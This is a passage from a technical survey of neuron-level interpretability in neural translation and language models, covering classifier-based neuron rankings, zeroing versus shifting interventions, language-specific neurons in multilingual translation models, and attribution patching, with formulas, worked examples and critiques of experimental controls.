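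Dalvi and colleagues used two-layer LSTM translation models like those of Bau and colleagues, for English–French in both directions and German to English. The encoder reads each sentence forwards and backwards, which gives 2,000 neurons over the two layers. They also trained LSTM language models on the source text. They ran 20,000 sentences through each model, recorded the activations at every word, and used automatic taggers to label the words with parts of speech, detailed grammatical forms and semantic categories such as "location".

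### From labels to a ranking

Let z be the vector of activations at a word. The classifier has one weight vector θ for each label, and the probability it assigns to label l is

P(l | z) = exp(θₗ·z) / Σₘ exp(θₘ·z)

where m runs over all the labels. Training chooses the weights that minimize

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is small when the classifier gives high probability to the correct label of each word i. The other two penalise large weights. The λ₁ penalty drives many weights to zero, which favours a few strong neurons, while the λ₂ penalty spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The λ₁ penalty is the same however this weight is divided, because the absolute weights still add up to 1. The λ₂ penalty is lower when the weight is divided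 equally, because the squared weights add up to 0.5, compared with 1 when all the weight is on one neuron.

Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001, which lowered accuracy on English parts of speech only from 94.0% to 93.4%.

For a single label, the ranking is the order of the absolute weights. For a whole set of labels, they raise a threshold p in steps from 1% to 100%. At each step they take, for every label, the fewest top neurons whose absolute weights make up p% of that label's total, and add any new neurons to the end of the list. Suppose the absolute weights of three neurons are:

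| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| verb | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Neurons A and C enter immediately because A has the largest weight for nouns and C has the largest for verbs. B enters once p passes 60%, because A alone covers only 60% of the total weight for nouns.

Ranking neurons with a linguistic classifier takes little computation. Recording the activations requires one pass of the encoder over 20,000 sentences, whereas ablating each of the 2,000 neurons on just 1,000 sentences would require two million translations. Unlike the correlation rankings, the method requires labels.

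### What the classifier's neurons track

Some neurons in the English–French model are easy to interpret. Neuron 1925 responds most strongly to month names, although "presidential" is also among its top ten words. Neuron 1960 responds to "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", and neuron 1590 responds to numbers. Neuron 1902 is strongly positive for "supports" and strongly negative for "misappropriated", so it distinguishes two verb forms. A classifier trained to predict whether a word is near the beginning, middle or end of its sentence identified the same position neurons that ranked highly by correlation across models.

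Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many neurons make up 25% of the total weight for a label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives need several dozen neurons, the full stop fewer than ten, and months a couple. They conclude that the model spreads open categories, which keep gaining new words, over more neurons than closed ones. The comparison between labels is reasonable, but the counts depend on the classifier's penalties. A larger λ₂ would spread the weight over more neurons even if the translation model stayed the same.

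### Damage to the classifier and damage to the translation

Most of the evidence for the classifier ranking comes from ablations in the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues kept the top or bottom 10% of neurons, set the rest of the classifier's input to zero, and measured its accuracy again. They also retrained the classifier on just the neurons they had kept. For English parts of speech the accuracies were:

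| Model | Neurons kept | Others set to zero | Classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (93.5% with all neurons) | top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| | bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Language model (92.9% with all neurons) | top 10% | 54.2% | 85.8% |
| | bottom 10% | 18.4% | 62.4% |

The gap between 69.8% and 15.8% is hard to avoid, because the procedure keeps the neurons with the largest weights and then tests the classifier that has those weights. The retrained classifiers are more informative. One retrained on only the bottom 10% of the translation model's neurons still reaches 80.6% accuracy, so information about parts of speech is present almost everywhere, though there is more of it near the top of the ranking.

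High accuracy is also less impressive because guessing each word's most frequent tag, without using the model, already gives 91.6% on English parts of speech. In two of the 12 combinations of model and labelling task, the classifier did worse than guessing this way.

None of these ablations affects a translation. Dalvi and colleagues did also ablate neurons in the translation models, mainly using the ranking by correlation across models. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in that ranking again lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points. In the language models, zeroing neurons from the top of the ranking raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, much more than zeroing them from the bottom. They also tried ranking neurons by the variance of their activations, which is even easier to compute, but the top neurons were mostly different and zeroing them did less damage.

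They tested the classifier rankings only on the English–French translation model, and show the result as a graph. Zeroing neurons in the classifier's order, for either parts of speech or semantic categories, did less damage than starting from the top of the correlation ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. Semantic neurons mattered slightly more than part-of-speech neurons. Like Bau and colleagues, they included no random control, so the graph can't show whether the classifier's rankings were better than a random order.

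Sajjad and colleagues conclude from these experiments that neurons for position, conjunctions and punctuation matter more to translation than neurons for core linguistic properties. That may be right for BLEU, but a ranking of neurons for parts of speech should predict a narrower effect, such as whether the model starts to confuse nouns with verbs, and Dalvi and colleagues didn't measure this.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

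Antverg and Belinkov object that accuracy tests of this kind mix the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier, so a high or low score may be due to the classifier rather than the choice of neurons.

To separate the quality of a ranking from the quality of the classifier that uses it, Antverg and Belinkov combined classifiers and rankings from different methods. One classifier was linear, as in Dalvi and colleagues' method. The other fits bell curves to the activations and builds its ranking by repeatedly adding the neuron that most improves its performance. They tested each classifier with both methods' rankings, a third ranking of their own, the reverse of all three, and a random ranking. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in M-BERT, a multilingual Transformer trained to fill in missing words. A "neuron" here is one of the 768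 numbers in a layer's output vector, rather than a feed-forward neuron.

In about half of the combinations, one of the classifiers did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking in the proper order. How well a classifier does with a ranking is therefore a poor guide to which neurons matter.

Memorization is part of the reason. Antverg and Belinkov also trained the classifiers on a control task in which every word has an arbitrary label, so a classifier can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Both classifiers were more accurate on the real labels than on the arbitrary ones, but the gap was smaller for the bell-curve classifier, which suggests that it relies more on memorization than the linear classifier does.

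Later work confirms that a classifier's high accuracy is weak evidence that its neurons were well chosen. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on randomly chosen neurons from BERT, an English model of the same type. Average accuracy on parts of speech was 81% with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100, where guessing would give 50%. The same numbers of neurons chosen by the best ranking gave 95% and 98%. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) reports that 500 of BERT's 9,984 neurons gave 95.9% accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 96.2% for all of them, but this is less striking given how well random neurons do. That study's control task is better evidence for its ranking, since accuracy on the real labels exceeded accuracy on arbitrary labels by 14 points with all the neurons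 and by 32 with the selected ones.

### Ranking by differences in mean activation

The ranking that Antverg and Belinkov introduce needs no classifier. For each value z of a property, such as masculine or feminine, they average a neuron's activation over all the words with that value. Calling this average qᵢ(z) for neuron i, the score is

rᵢ = Σ |qᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z′)|

where the sum runs over pairs of values. With only two values, the score is simply the difference between two means. A neuron that averages 0.7 on feminine words and 0.1 on masculine words scores 0.6. Computing the ranking takes one pass over the labelled text, some averaging and a sort.

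The score ignores how much a neuron's activation varies within each group. A neuron whose activation ranges widely can have a large difference in means and still separate masculine from feminine words poorly. This may be why the ranking usually did worse than the other two in the classifier tests.

Fan and colleagues compared it with five other methods, hypothesizing that neurons chosen by several methods are more informative. The mean-difference method agreed best with the rest, sharing up to 66% of its top neurons with Dalvi and colleagues' ranking. But all six methods select neurons that correlate with a label, so they may agree on neurons that have no effect on the output.

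### Zeroing compared with shifting

Antverg and Belinkov therefore intervened in the models themselves. They changed the top k neurons at every word that has the property, ran the remaining layers, and looked at the word the model produced. They hid none of the words, so an undisturbed model should mostly reproduce its input. The *error rate* is the share of words the model got wrong. Among these errors, they also counted intended changes, in which only the chosen property of the word changed. If the property is tense, turning "makes" into "made" counts as an intended change, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" does not.

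They compared two interventions. One sets the neurons to zero. The other shifts each activation h from the average for the current value z towards the average for a different value z′:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ × (qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z))

The multiplier αᵢ is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 at the bottom of the ranking. A multiplier of 1 would move a typical masculine activation to the feminine average, so a multiplier of 8 moves it far past that average. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum values from 1 to 12 on separate data and chose 8 as a compromise, because small shifts produced few intended changes and large ones caused more unrelated errors.

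The two interventions gave very different results on the same neurons. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the top 50 neurons by mean difference produced a 1% error rate and no intended changes. Shifting those 50 neurons produced a 49% error rate, and 37% of all words came out as the right word in the wrong gender.

Judged by zeroing, none of the rankings would have looked good. In most combinations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the error rate. After they zeroed 600 or 700, the model made many errors, but most of its output was meaningless punctuation. Zeroing from the bottom of a ranking sometimes worked better than zeroing from the top.

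Shifting did separate them. This table gives the share of words that changed as intended in layer 2 of M-BERT, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Property | Linear classifier | Bell-curve classifier | Mean differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
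| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |

Mean differences produced more intended changes than the linear classifier in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, property and layer. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the two methods were nearly even, with mean differences ahead in 11 combinations, behind in 8 and tied in 5. The bell-curve ranking was usually last in both models, although it had done best with small sets of neurons in the classifier tests. A ranking that is good at finding information can therefore still be poor at finding neurons that affect the output.

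The linear ranking in these tests is a variant of the one Dalvi and colleagues proposed. Antverg and Belinkov found that the original procedure took equal numbers of neurons for every label, even when one label depended on ten neurons and another on two. They instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels, and report that this worked better.

A more serious problem is that the comparison may favor the mean-difference ranking. Shifting moves each neuron in proportion to its difference in means, and this ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences first. For a property with two values, no other choice of 50 neurons would move the activations further in total if every multiplier were equal, so some of the ranking's advantage may come from larger shifts. Shifting neurons from the bottom of this ranking had no effect because their means barely differ, so the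 shift hardly moves them. Antverg and Belinkov criticize earlier work for testing a ranking with the classifier that produced it, but their own test has a milder version of the same fault. A fairer test would move every set of neurons the same total distance.

### When zeroing has no effect

If zeroing a shortlist of neurons doesn't change the output, the ranking may be wrong, or the intervention may be too weak to reveal the neurons' effect. Suppose ten neurons each average +0.5 on feminine words and −0.5 on masculine ones, and the model produces the feminine form whenever their sum is positive. On a typical feminine word the sum is 5. Zeroing one neuron reduces it to 4.5, and zeroing nine leaves 0.5, so the model still produces the feminine form. Zeroing fewer than ten neurons therefore wouldn't reveal that all ten affect the output.

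Shifting one neuron towards the masculine average with a multiplier of 8 takes its activation from 0.5 to −7.5, which lowers the sum to −3 and makes the word masculine. This shows that the output responds to the neuron, but it greatly exaggerates the neuron's normal role, since a shift to the ordinary masculine value would leave the sum at 4. A large shift can therefore make a minor neuron look decisive, while zeroing is liable to miss neurons that share a function.

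Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, found a similar contrast in BERT, though they changed directions in the activation vector rather than single neurons. Using the same classifiers, they either removed the information about whether a subject was singular or plural, or set it to the opposite value. They checked the result with separate classifiers. On a scale from 0 to 1, setting the opposite value scored 1.00 for how completely it changed the property, while removal scored 0.33. The overall scores, which also account for damage to other information, were 0.83 for setting the opposite value and 0.46 for removal. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal may be a flawed aim, because every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so there is no real example for the altered activations to resemble.

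Setting the opposite value can also lower accuracy further than removal can, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable. Perfect removal leaves a model guessing between "lock" and "locks", so accuracy falls to around 50%. Setting the opposite value pushes the model toward the wrong form, and accuracy can fall to zero. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a 32-billion-parameter model, where patching in activations from a contrasting input reduced accuracy more than replacing the same neurons' activations with zero or their mean.

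*Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new classifier on the ablated activations before interpreting the ablation. This check takes little compute. If the new classifier can still detect the property, the model may be able to as well, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the property is irrelevant. Dalvi and colleagues' retrained classifiers suggest that the property would often still be detectable in a translation encoder.

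### Later tests of classifier-selected neurons

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used a classifier to select neurons that distinguish human writing from AI-generated text. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages left accuracy largely intact. Patching in their activations from AI-generated texts caused 1% to 8% of human texts to be classified as AI-generated, 10 to 16 times as many as with random neurons. However, a second classifier trained on BERT's activations made these classifications. Like Dalvi and colleagues' masking experiment, this one shows what a classifier depends on but does not show whether BERT itself uses the neurons.

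Studies that measured a model's own behavior are less encouraging for classifier rankings. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) could predict from a handful of neurons whether a language model was about to call an external tool, such as a search engine, when it shouldn't. But intervening on the neurons with large classifier weights had no more effect than the controls. They succeeded when they instead selected neurons that write strongly to the layer's output, averaged those neurons' combined output over correct and failed runs, and pushed the model along the difference. This could raise or lower how often the model called tools, and it had a clearly larger effect than pushing along random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for features, which are directions extracted from a model's activations. Ablating the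 features most closely aligned with a classifier changed the classifier's output a good deal but changed the model's answers much less.

These later experiments all use BERT or general language models. The nearest equivalent in a translation model is Bau and colleagues' tense experiment, in which they also used labels to choose neurons and moved the activations towards the desired value. Zeroing the same tense neuron across the whole test set and counting the verbs that change tense would show whether zeroing is as weak a test in a translation model as it was in M-BERT.

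## Shared and language-specific neurons in multilingual Transformer translation models

The translation models described so far each handle one source language and one target language. A multilingual model translates between many languages with a single set of weights, and a language token in the input determines the target language. Joint training helps languages with little training data but can hurt those with plenty, because weights that suit one language may not suit another. Researchers have therefore looked for neurons that matter for only some languages, mainly to improve translation by giving each language its own part of the network.

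### A score for every language pair

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, started from an ordinary multilingual Transformer and scored every neuron separately for each language pair, counting Italian to English and English to Italian as different pairs. They tried two scores. For neuron i and pair m:

gradient score: Θₘ(i) = average of |hᵢ × ∂L/∂hᵢ|

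activation score: Θₘ(i) = average of |hᵢ|

Here h is the neuron's activation, L is the model's loss, and the average runs over training examples from pair m. The gradient score uses the absolute value of the first-order estimate of how much zero ablation would change the loss. Because the sign is dropped before averaging, a neuron can have a nonzero score even if zeroing it would leave the average loss unchanged. For example, if zeroing a neuron would raise the loss by 0.1 on half the sentences and lower it by 0.1 on the other half, the neuron scores about 0.1.

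Xie and colleagues argue that the estimate should be accurate because the slope of the loss is nearly constant in a network that uses max(0, x). The argument is only partly convincing, since attention, normalization and the loss itself are all nonlinear, and setting an activation to zero can be a large change. They didn't compare the scores with the effects of zeroing individual neurons.

Their neurons also differ from the feed-forward neurons defined earlier. *Neuron Specialization* (Tan, Wu and Monz, 2024) describes them as the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward blocks. Each block has 512 outputs, so the model has 15,360 of these neurons. Zeroing each one on 1,000 sentences from each of eight language pairs would take about 123 million forward passes. Computing the gradient score on all 1.8 million training examples for those pairs takes as much computation as about 5.4 million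 forward passes, and a sample of the examples would probably be enough.

### Dividing the neurons between pairs

Within each layer, Xie and colleagues rank the neurons by their average score over all pairs and make the top 90% general, meaning that every pair uses them. Each remaining neuron gets a threshold,

λ(i) = 0.7 × the largest Θₘ(i) over all pairs m

and goes to every pair for which its score exceeds the threshold.

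Suppose a layer has 30 neurons and the model translates English into Spanish and Finnish. The top 27 neurons become general, which leaves P, Q and R to divide. The table also includes S, one of the general neurons:

| Neuron | Score for Spanish | Score for Finnish | Average | Threshold | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.070 | 0.070 | Spanish |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.042 | both |
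| R | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.063 | Finnish |
| S | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.160 | none | both |

Neuron S matters 15 times as much for Spanish as for Finnish, but it is classified as general because its average importance across language pairs is high. The "language-specific" neurons all come from the tenth of each layer with the lowest average importance. This is reasonable when the goal is to improve a model, because restricting the least useful neurons risks little. But a researcher who wanted to know which neurons Spanish depends on would put S at the top of the list. Misclassifying neurons like S is less of a problem with more language pairs, because a neuron that matters to only one pair then has a lower average.

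After allocating the neurons, Xie and colleagues train the model further. When the model processes a sentence from one language pair, in training or in use, they set to zero every neuron that belongs only to other pairs. They also tried allocating neurons by source or target language alone, but allocating by pair worked best.

### Translation gains, and where the specific neurons lie

The first test used eight pairs among English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch. The second used English into 12 other European languages. Average BLEU scores were:

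| Model | Eight pairs | English into 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multilingual model | 28.87 | 36.26 |
| With small added modules for each pair | 29.65 | 36.49 |
| Allocation by activation score | 29.89 | 36.66 |
| Allocation by gradient score | 30.12 | 36.58 |

Both allocations beat the ordinary model without adding any weights. The largest gain for a single pair in the first test was 1.7 points, for English to Romanian. The gradient score did slightly better in the first test but worse in the second, so taking the model's output into account didn't clearly produce a better allocation. Xie and colleagues don't report a random allocation, or an ordinary model with the same extra training, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the choice of neurons.

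To locate the language-specific neurons, Xie and colleagues measured what share of each layer's non-general neurons were assigned to each language pair. The share was highest in the third and fourth layers of both the encoder and the decoder, so neurons near the first and last layers tended to serve fewer pairs. In the attention blocks, nearly all the non-general neurons were assigned to every pair, so these blocks had almost no language-specific neurons. In the feed-forward blocks, the share fell with depth, and they conclude that the upper feed-forward layers matter most for individual languages. These results are hard to reconcile for the lowest layers, where both kinds of block seem to share their neurons widely but the layer as a whole does not.

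Neurons had similar importance scores for related languages. In the sixth layer, most neurons were about as important for Spanish as for Portuguese, while their importance for Finnish had no obvious relation to either.

### Erasing neurons after the model has adapted

Xie and colleagues disabled neurons only in the fine-tuned model. Zeroing a random 20% of the general neurons lowered BLEU by about 15 to 20 points for every language pair. Zeroing a random half of the neurons specific to one pair greatly lowered that pair's score and only slightly lowered the others.

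The training largely guarantees this result. A neuron that belongs only to Italian–English is already zero when the model translates English into Romanian, so erasing it can't affect that pair. The slight losses in other pairs must come from neurons that several pairs share. If Xie and colleagues had assigned neurons to language pairs at random and trained the model in the same way, erasing one pair's exclusive neurons would have affected the other pairs just as little.

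The comparison between general and specific neurons is also uneven, because in a block of 512 neurons, 20% of the general ones is about 92, while half of the specific ones is at most 26. Zeroing the neurons in the original model, with a matched random set as a control, would test whether they were specialized to begin with.

### Selecting neurons by how often they activate

Tan and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a division found this way may be a product of changing the network. They select neurons from the unmodified model instead, and theirs are feed-forward neurons in the usual sense, which are either active or exactly zero. For each language pair, they count the validation sentences in which a neuron is active on at least one token. Calling this count a(i), they take the neurons of a layer in descending order until

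Σ a(i) over the selected neurons ≥ 0.95 × Σ a(i) over the whole layer

If five neurons are active in 100, 80, 60, 6 and 4 sentences, the total is 250 and the target is 237.5. The first three counts add up to 240, so the rule selects only those three neurons.

The rule needs only forward passes over a validation set. It ignores how strongly a neuron activates and whether the output depends on it, so a neuron that is rarely active but essential for one construction can drop out. It also selects neurons that are active in every language. What Tan and colleagues call specialized neurons are therefore all the neurons that a pair uses often, and only the differences between pairs reflect specialization. They measure these with the intersection over union:

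IoU = neurons in both sets / neurons in at least one set

Two sets of 3,000 neurons that share 2,400 have an IoU of 2,400 / 3,600, or 67%.

Tan and colleagues' main model translates between English and 30 languages from five families, and has 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. In the first decoder layer, the neurons for target languages from the same family usually overlap more than those for languages from different families. Arabic and Hebrew overlap strongly despite their different scripts, as do Maltese and the Romance languages, from which Maltese has borrowed much of its vocabulary. A family tree that the researchers built from the overlaps alone largely matched the real relationships between the languages.

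Overlap between all languages rises from layer to layer in the encoder and falls in the decoder. This is consistent with a model that converts different source languages into a more shared form, then converts that form into the target language. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, found the encoder's upper feed-forward layers to be the most language-specific. The two studies use different units and scores, so they may not be measuring the same thing.

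### Does the gain depend on which neurons?

Tan and colleagues then trained the model further with a mask for each pair that switches off all the feed-forward neurons outside the pair's set. The ordinary model averaged 27.7 BLEU, and the changes were:

| Method | Average change in BLEU |
|---|---|
| Further training without masks | +0.1 |
| Random masks | −0.2 |
| LaSS | +0.5 |
| Added modules for each pair (87% more weights) | +0.8 |
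| Masks based on activation frequency | +1.3 |

LaSS, an earlier method, finds a subnetwork for each language pair by fine-tuning the model on that pair and then removing weights. This took 33 hours on four GPUs, compared with 5 minutes for counting activations. Tan and colleagues also combined the encoder mask from one training pair with the decoder mask from another to handle pairs that the model had never seen in training, such as German to Hindi. Translation improved for 847 of 870 such pairs. On a smaller dataset, the gain was 1.7 points for translation into English but only 0.3 for translation out of English.

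The first two rows of the table are controls that Xie and colleagues lacked. They show that neither extra training nor masking in itself explains the gain. But the random masks, which removed 30% of the weights leading into the feed-forward neurons, are a weak test of whether the frequency masks found language-specific neurons. The frequency rule switches off neurons that were seldom active for a language pair. A random mask also switches off some that are active in nearly every sentence, so it would do worse even if every language used the same neurons.

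A stronger control would give all languages one mask based on activation frequency across the whole dataset. If that produced the same gain, the gain would not depend on differences between languages. Another control would shuffle the neurons within each layer in the same way for every language, which would change the neurons in each mask but preserve its size and the overlap between related languages.

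Even with these controls, a BLEU gain would not measure the causal effects of individual neurons, because further training lets the remaining neurons adapt. Tan and colleagues also tried much smaller sets, setting 70% to 83% of the relevant feed-forward weights to zero, and still gained 0.6 BLEU points over the ordinary model. Many of the neurons they switched off must have contributed to the original model's translations, but further training compensated for their loss. Applying the masks before further training would show how much each language initially depends on the neurons outside its set. Tan and colleagues don't report that test, and they never disable one language's selected neurons to see whether translation into that language suffers most.

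### Reading neurons from the weights of NLLB-200

Neurons can also be ranked without running the model on any text. *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model* (Ruiz Wilson, 2024) does this for the last feed-forward layer of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. It studies the 600-million-parameter version, which has 12 encoder layers, 12 decoder layers and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, according to *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026). The last feed-forward layer has 4,096 neurons.

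After the last layer, the model multiplies its vector by a matrix that has one column uₜ for each token t, and the result is the token's logit. A neuron with activation a and value vector v therefore contributes

a × (v · uₜ)

to the logit of token t. The product v · uₜ depends only on the weights, so one matrix multiplication gives it for every neuron and every token. When the neuron is active, tokens with positive products become more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. The formula leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vector.

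To connect neurons with languages, Ruiz Wilson counted how often each token occurs in 243 million tokens of text from 108 languages. For each neuron, he took the tokens with the highest products, or the lowest, and added up the probabilities that they belong to each language. At first nearly every neuron appeared to favor English, because 31% of the text was English, so he recalculated the probabilities as if all languages were equally common. He then ranked the neurons by entropy:

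H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

where pₗ is the neuron's share for language l. Entropy is low when a few languages account for most of the total. He also tried a score from search engines, TF-IDF, which gives less weight to tokens that occur in many languages. It often separated the languages more clearly.

The neuron with the lowest entropy favors tokens from Bantu languages. Neuron 2949 makes Macedonian tokens and Cyrillic-script Serbian and Bosnian tokens less likely. The probabilities had suggested English and Bosnian, and only TF-IDF revealed this more plausible grouping. Neuron 2088 is associated with both written forms of Norwegian and with a separate group of South Slavic languages that includes Slovenian and Croatian. Neuron 2865 has high entropy and is not tied to a particular language, but its function is easy to recognize because it makes punctuation marks less likely.

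The abstract mentions activations, but the results come from the weights alone, and the thesis includes no interventions. The weights show what a neuron would do if it were active, but not when it is active or how strongly. The Bantu neuron might be active throughout a translation into Swahili and help keep the output in Swahili, or it might rarely be active.

Intervening on neurons in the last feed-forward layer would take unusually little computation, because only the final normalization and the logits come after it. A researcher could run the model once on a fixed translation and recompute only those final steps for each of the 4,096 neurons. Comparing the results for Swahili and French would show whether the Bantu neuron affects one more than the other.

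*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) finds that NLLB-200's encoder represents a word approximately as the sum of an overall average, a vector for the concept, a vector for the language and a remainder. A language vector can be spread over many neurons, none of which would stand out in a ranking, so some information about language may not belong to any single neuron.

### Interventions without further training

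Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, disabled attention heads in a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English, without retraining it. They compared quick scores with a slow search. One quick score, confidence, is the average of a head's largest attention weight at each position. The slow search disables each remaining head in turn, permanently removes the one whose absence hurts BLEU least, and repeats. Searching the encoder's 96 heads this way requires translating the 1,771 development sentences 4,656 times for each language pair.

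The quick scores were better than a random order for deciding which heads to remove, and the slow search was better still. About 30% of the heads could be removed with little loss in BLEU. The quick scores rated the same heads as important for every language pair. The slow search mostly agreed, but it found a few pair-specific heads that the quick scores had missed. Removing one decoder head that attends to the source sentence raised BLEU by 0.03 for Korean and lowered it by up to 0.5 for the other languages. One encoder head was very important for Korean but not for Spanish.

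The most direct intervention on neurons is by Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*. They studied SeamlessM4T v2, an encoder-decoder model that translates speech and text and whose text encoder follows NLLB's design. They counted any hidden dimension as a neuron, including those in attention blocks, and ranked neurons by average precision, a method adapted from work on language-specific neurons in language models. This method sorts examples by a neuron's activation and gives the neuron a score near 1 if the examples in the target language come first.

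Nakai and colleagues selected the 1,000 highest-ranked and 1,000 lowest-ranked neurons during speech recognition and replaced their activations with median values. They then measured how much of the output was in the script of the language they were steering towards. In the table, "step" is the number of output tokens at which they recorded the activations used for the ranking, and both controls come from step 11:

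| Task | Steered towards | Random neurons | Middle-ranked neurons | Selected at step 1 | Selected at step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese speech recognition | German | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 95.6% |
| German speech recognition | Chinese | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.8% |
| Repeating Chinese text | German | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 59.0% |
| Repeating German text | Chinese | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31.7% |

Neurons selected at the first output token had no more effect than the controls, while those selected at later tokens often changed the language. Recording activations at the wrong token can therefore produce a useless shortlist. Nakai and colleagues say Tan and colleagues' method records activations only at the decoder's first step, but Tan and colleagues report combining activations over all the tokens in a sentence, so this criticism may not apply to their method.

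The changed output usually kept its meaning, but half of the speech-recognition outputs that Nakai and colleagues inspected at step 11 turned into repeated text. In the text encoder, the neurons that best distinguished languages were most common in the first layer, which is consistent with Tan and colleagues' account of the encoder.

The random control may have the same weakness as Antverg and Belinkov's shifting experiment. If the medians come from text in the target language, the intervention shifts the activations of the selected neurons much further than those of random ones, because the selected neurons' activations differ most between languages. Nakai and colleagues tested these interventions only on speech recognition and text repetition, so these neurons' effect on translation remains unmeasured.

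## Attribution patching: a gradient shortlist followed by real interventions

The translation studies described so far tested the neurons that their rankings selected, but none counted the important neurons that the rankings missed. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted such misses for a gradient ranking in language models. They measured the real effects of individual neurons, then calculated how many forward passes different search methods would have needed to find the neurons with the largest effects.

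The ranking they tested is Nanda's attribution patching, which uses the first-order estimate (the change in activation times the gradient) and takes the replacement activation from a contrasting input.

### Scoring every neuron with three runs

Suppose a model is translating "The boy sees the dog" into German, and we want to know which neurons set the tense of the verb. The contrasting sentence is "The boy saw the dog". The two sentences need the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. The translation so far is "Der Junge" in both cases, and the metric is the logit of "sieht" (sees) minus the logit of "sah" (saw). The procedure is:

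1. Run the model on the first sentence and record the metric and every neuron's activation a at every token.
2. Run it on the contrasting sentence and record the activations a′.
3. Backpropagate from the metric in the first run, which gives a gradient for every neuron at every token.
4. Multiply a − a′ by the gradient to estimate how much the metric would drop if a′ replaced a.
5. Sort the estimates by size, ignoring the sign, and patch the neurons for real, starting from the top.

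Here are four made-up neurons:

| Neuron | a | a′ | Gradient | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 3.1 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Neuron B ranks first although it is nearly inactive on the original sentence. It activates on the past tense and lowers the score of "sieht", so patching in its past-tense activation should make the model less likely to produce "sieht". Neuron C may be essential for producing a German verb at all, but its activation is the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

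Steps 1 to 3 take about as much computation as four forward passes, however many neurons the model has. Kramár and colleagues treat each neuron at each token as a separate candidate. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt has 2.7 billion candidates.

With many pairs of sentences, they average the absolute values of their estimates, as Xie and colleagues did with their gradient score. Neurons whose effects average out to zero can then rank highly, but this does little harm here because real patching removes them from the shortlist. Averaging signed estimates would be riskier, since errors in the estimates could make an important neuron's positive and negative scores cancel.

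Kramár and colleagues patch activations from the contrasting input into the original run, the reverse of Nanda's procedure. They also briefly tried Nanda's direction on a task where the model has to predict a name. Their ranking was noticeably worse, and they say they have no satisfactory explanation.

### Counting the cost of a search

The cost of finding the top x neurons is the number of forward passes needed to compute the ranking, plus the number of neurons one has to patch before reaching all x of them. Suppose attribution patching places the five neurons with the largest true effects at ranks 1, 3, 2, 12 and 900. If the ranking itself costs four passes, the totals are:

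| Top x neurons | Lowest rank among them | Cost with attribution patching | Cost with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 900 | 904 | 5 |

The oracle is an imaginary ranking that takes no compute and puts the neurons in the right order. Verifying each neuron still takes one pass, so no real method can find x neurons in fewer than x passes.

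In the last row, a single false negative makes the search take more than 50 times as many passes. Kramár and colleagues therefore also report how many passes it takes to find 90% of the top neurons. In the example, finding four of the five takes only 16 passes.

To compare methods by a single number, they average the ratio of cost to oracle cost on a logarithmic scale:

log(relative cost) = Σ (1/x) log(cost(x) / x), divided by Σ (1/x)

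The weight 1/x gives the first ten neurons about as much influence as the next ninety. The relative cost in the example is about 5.5, compared with 1 for the oracle.

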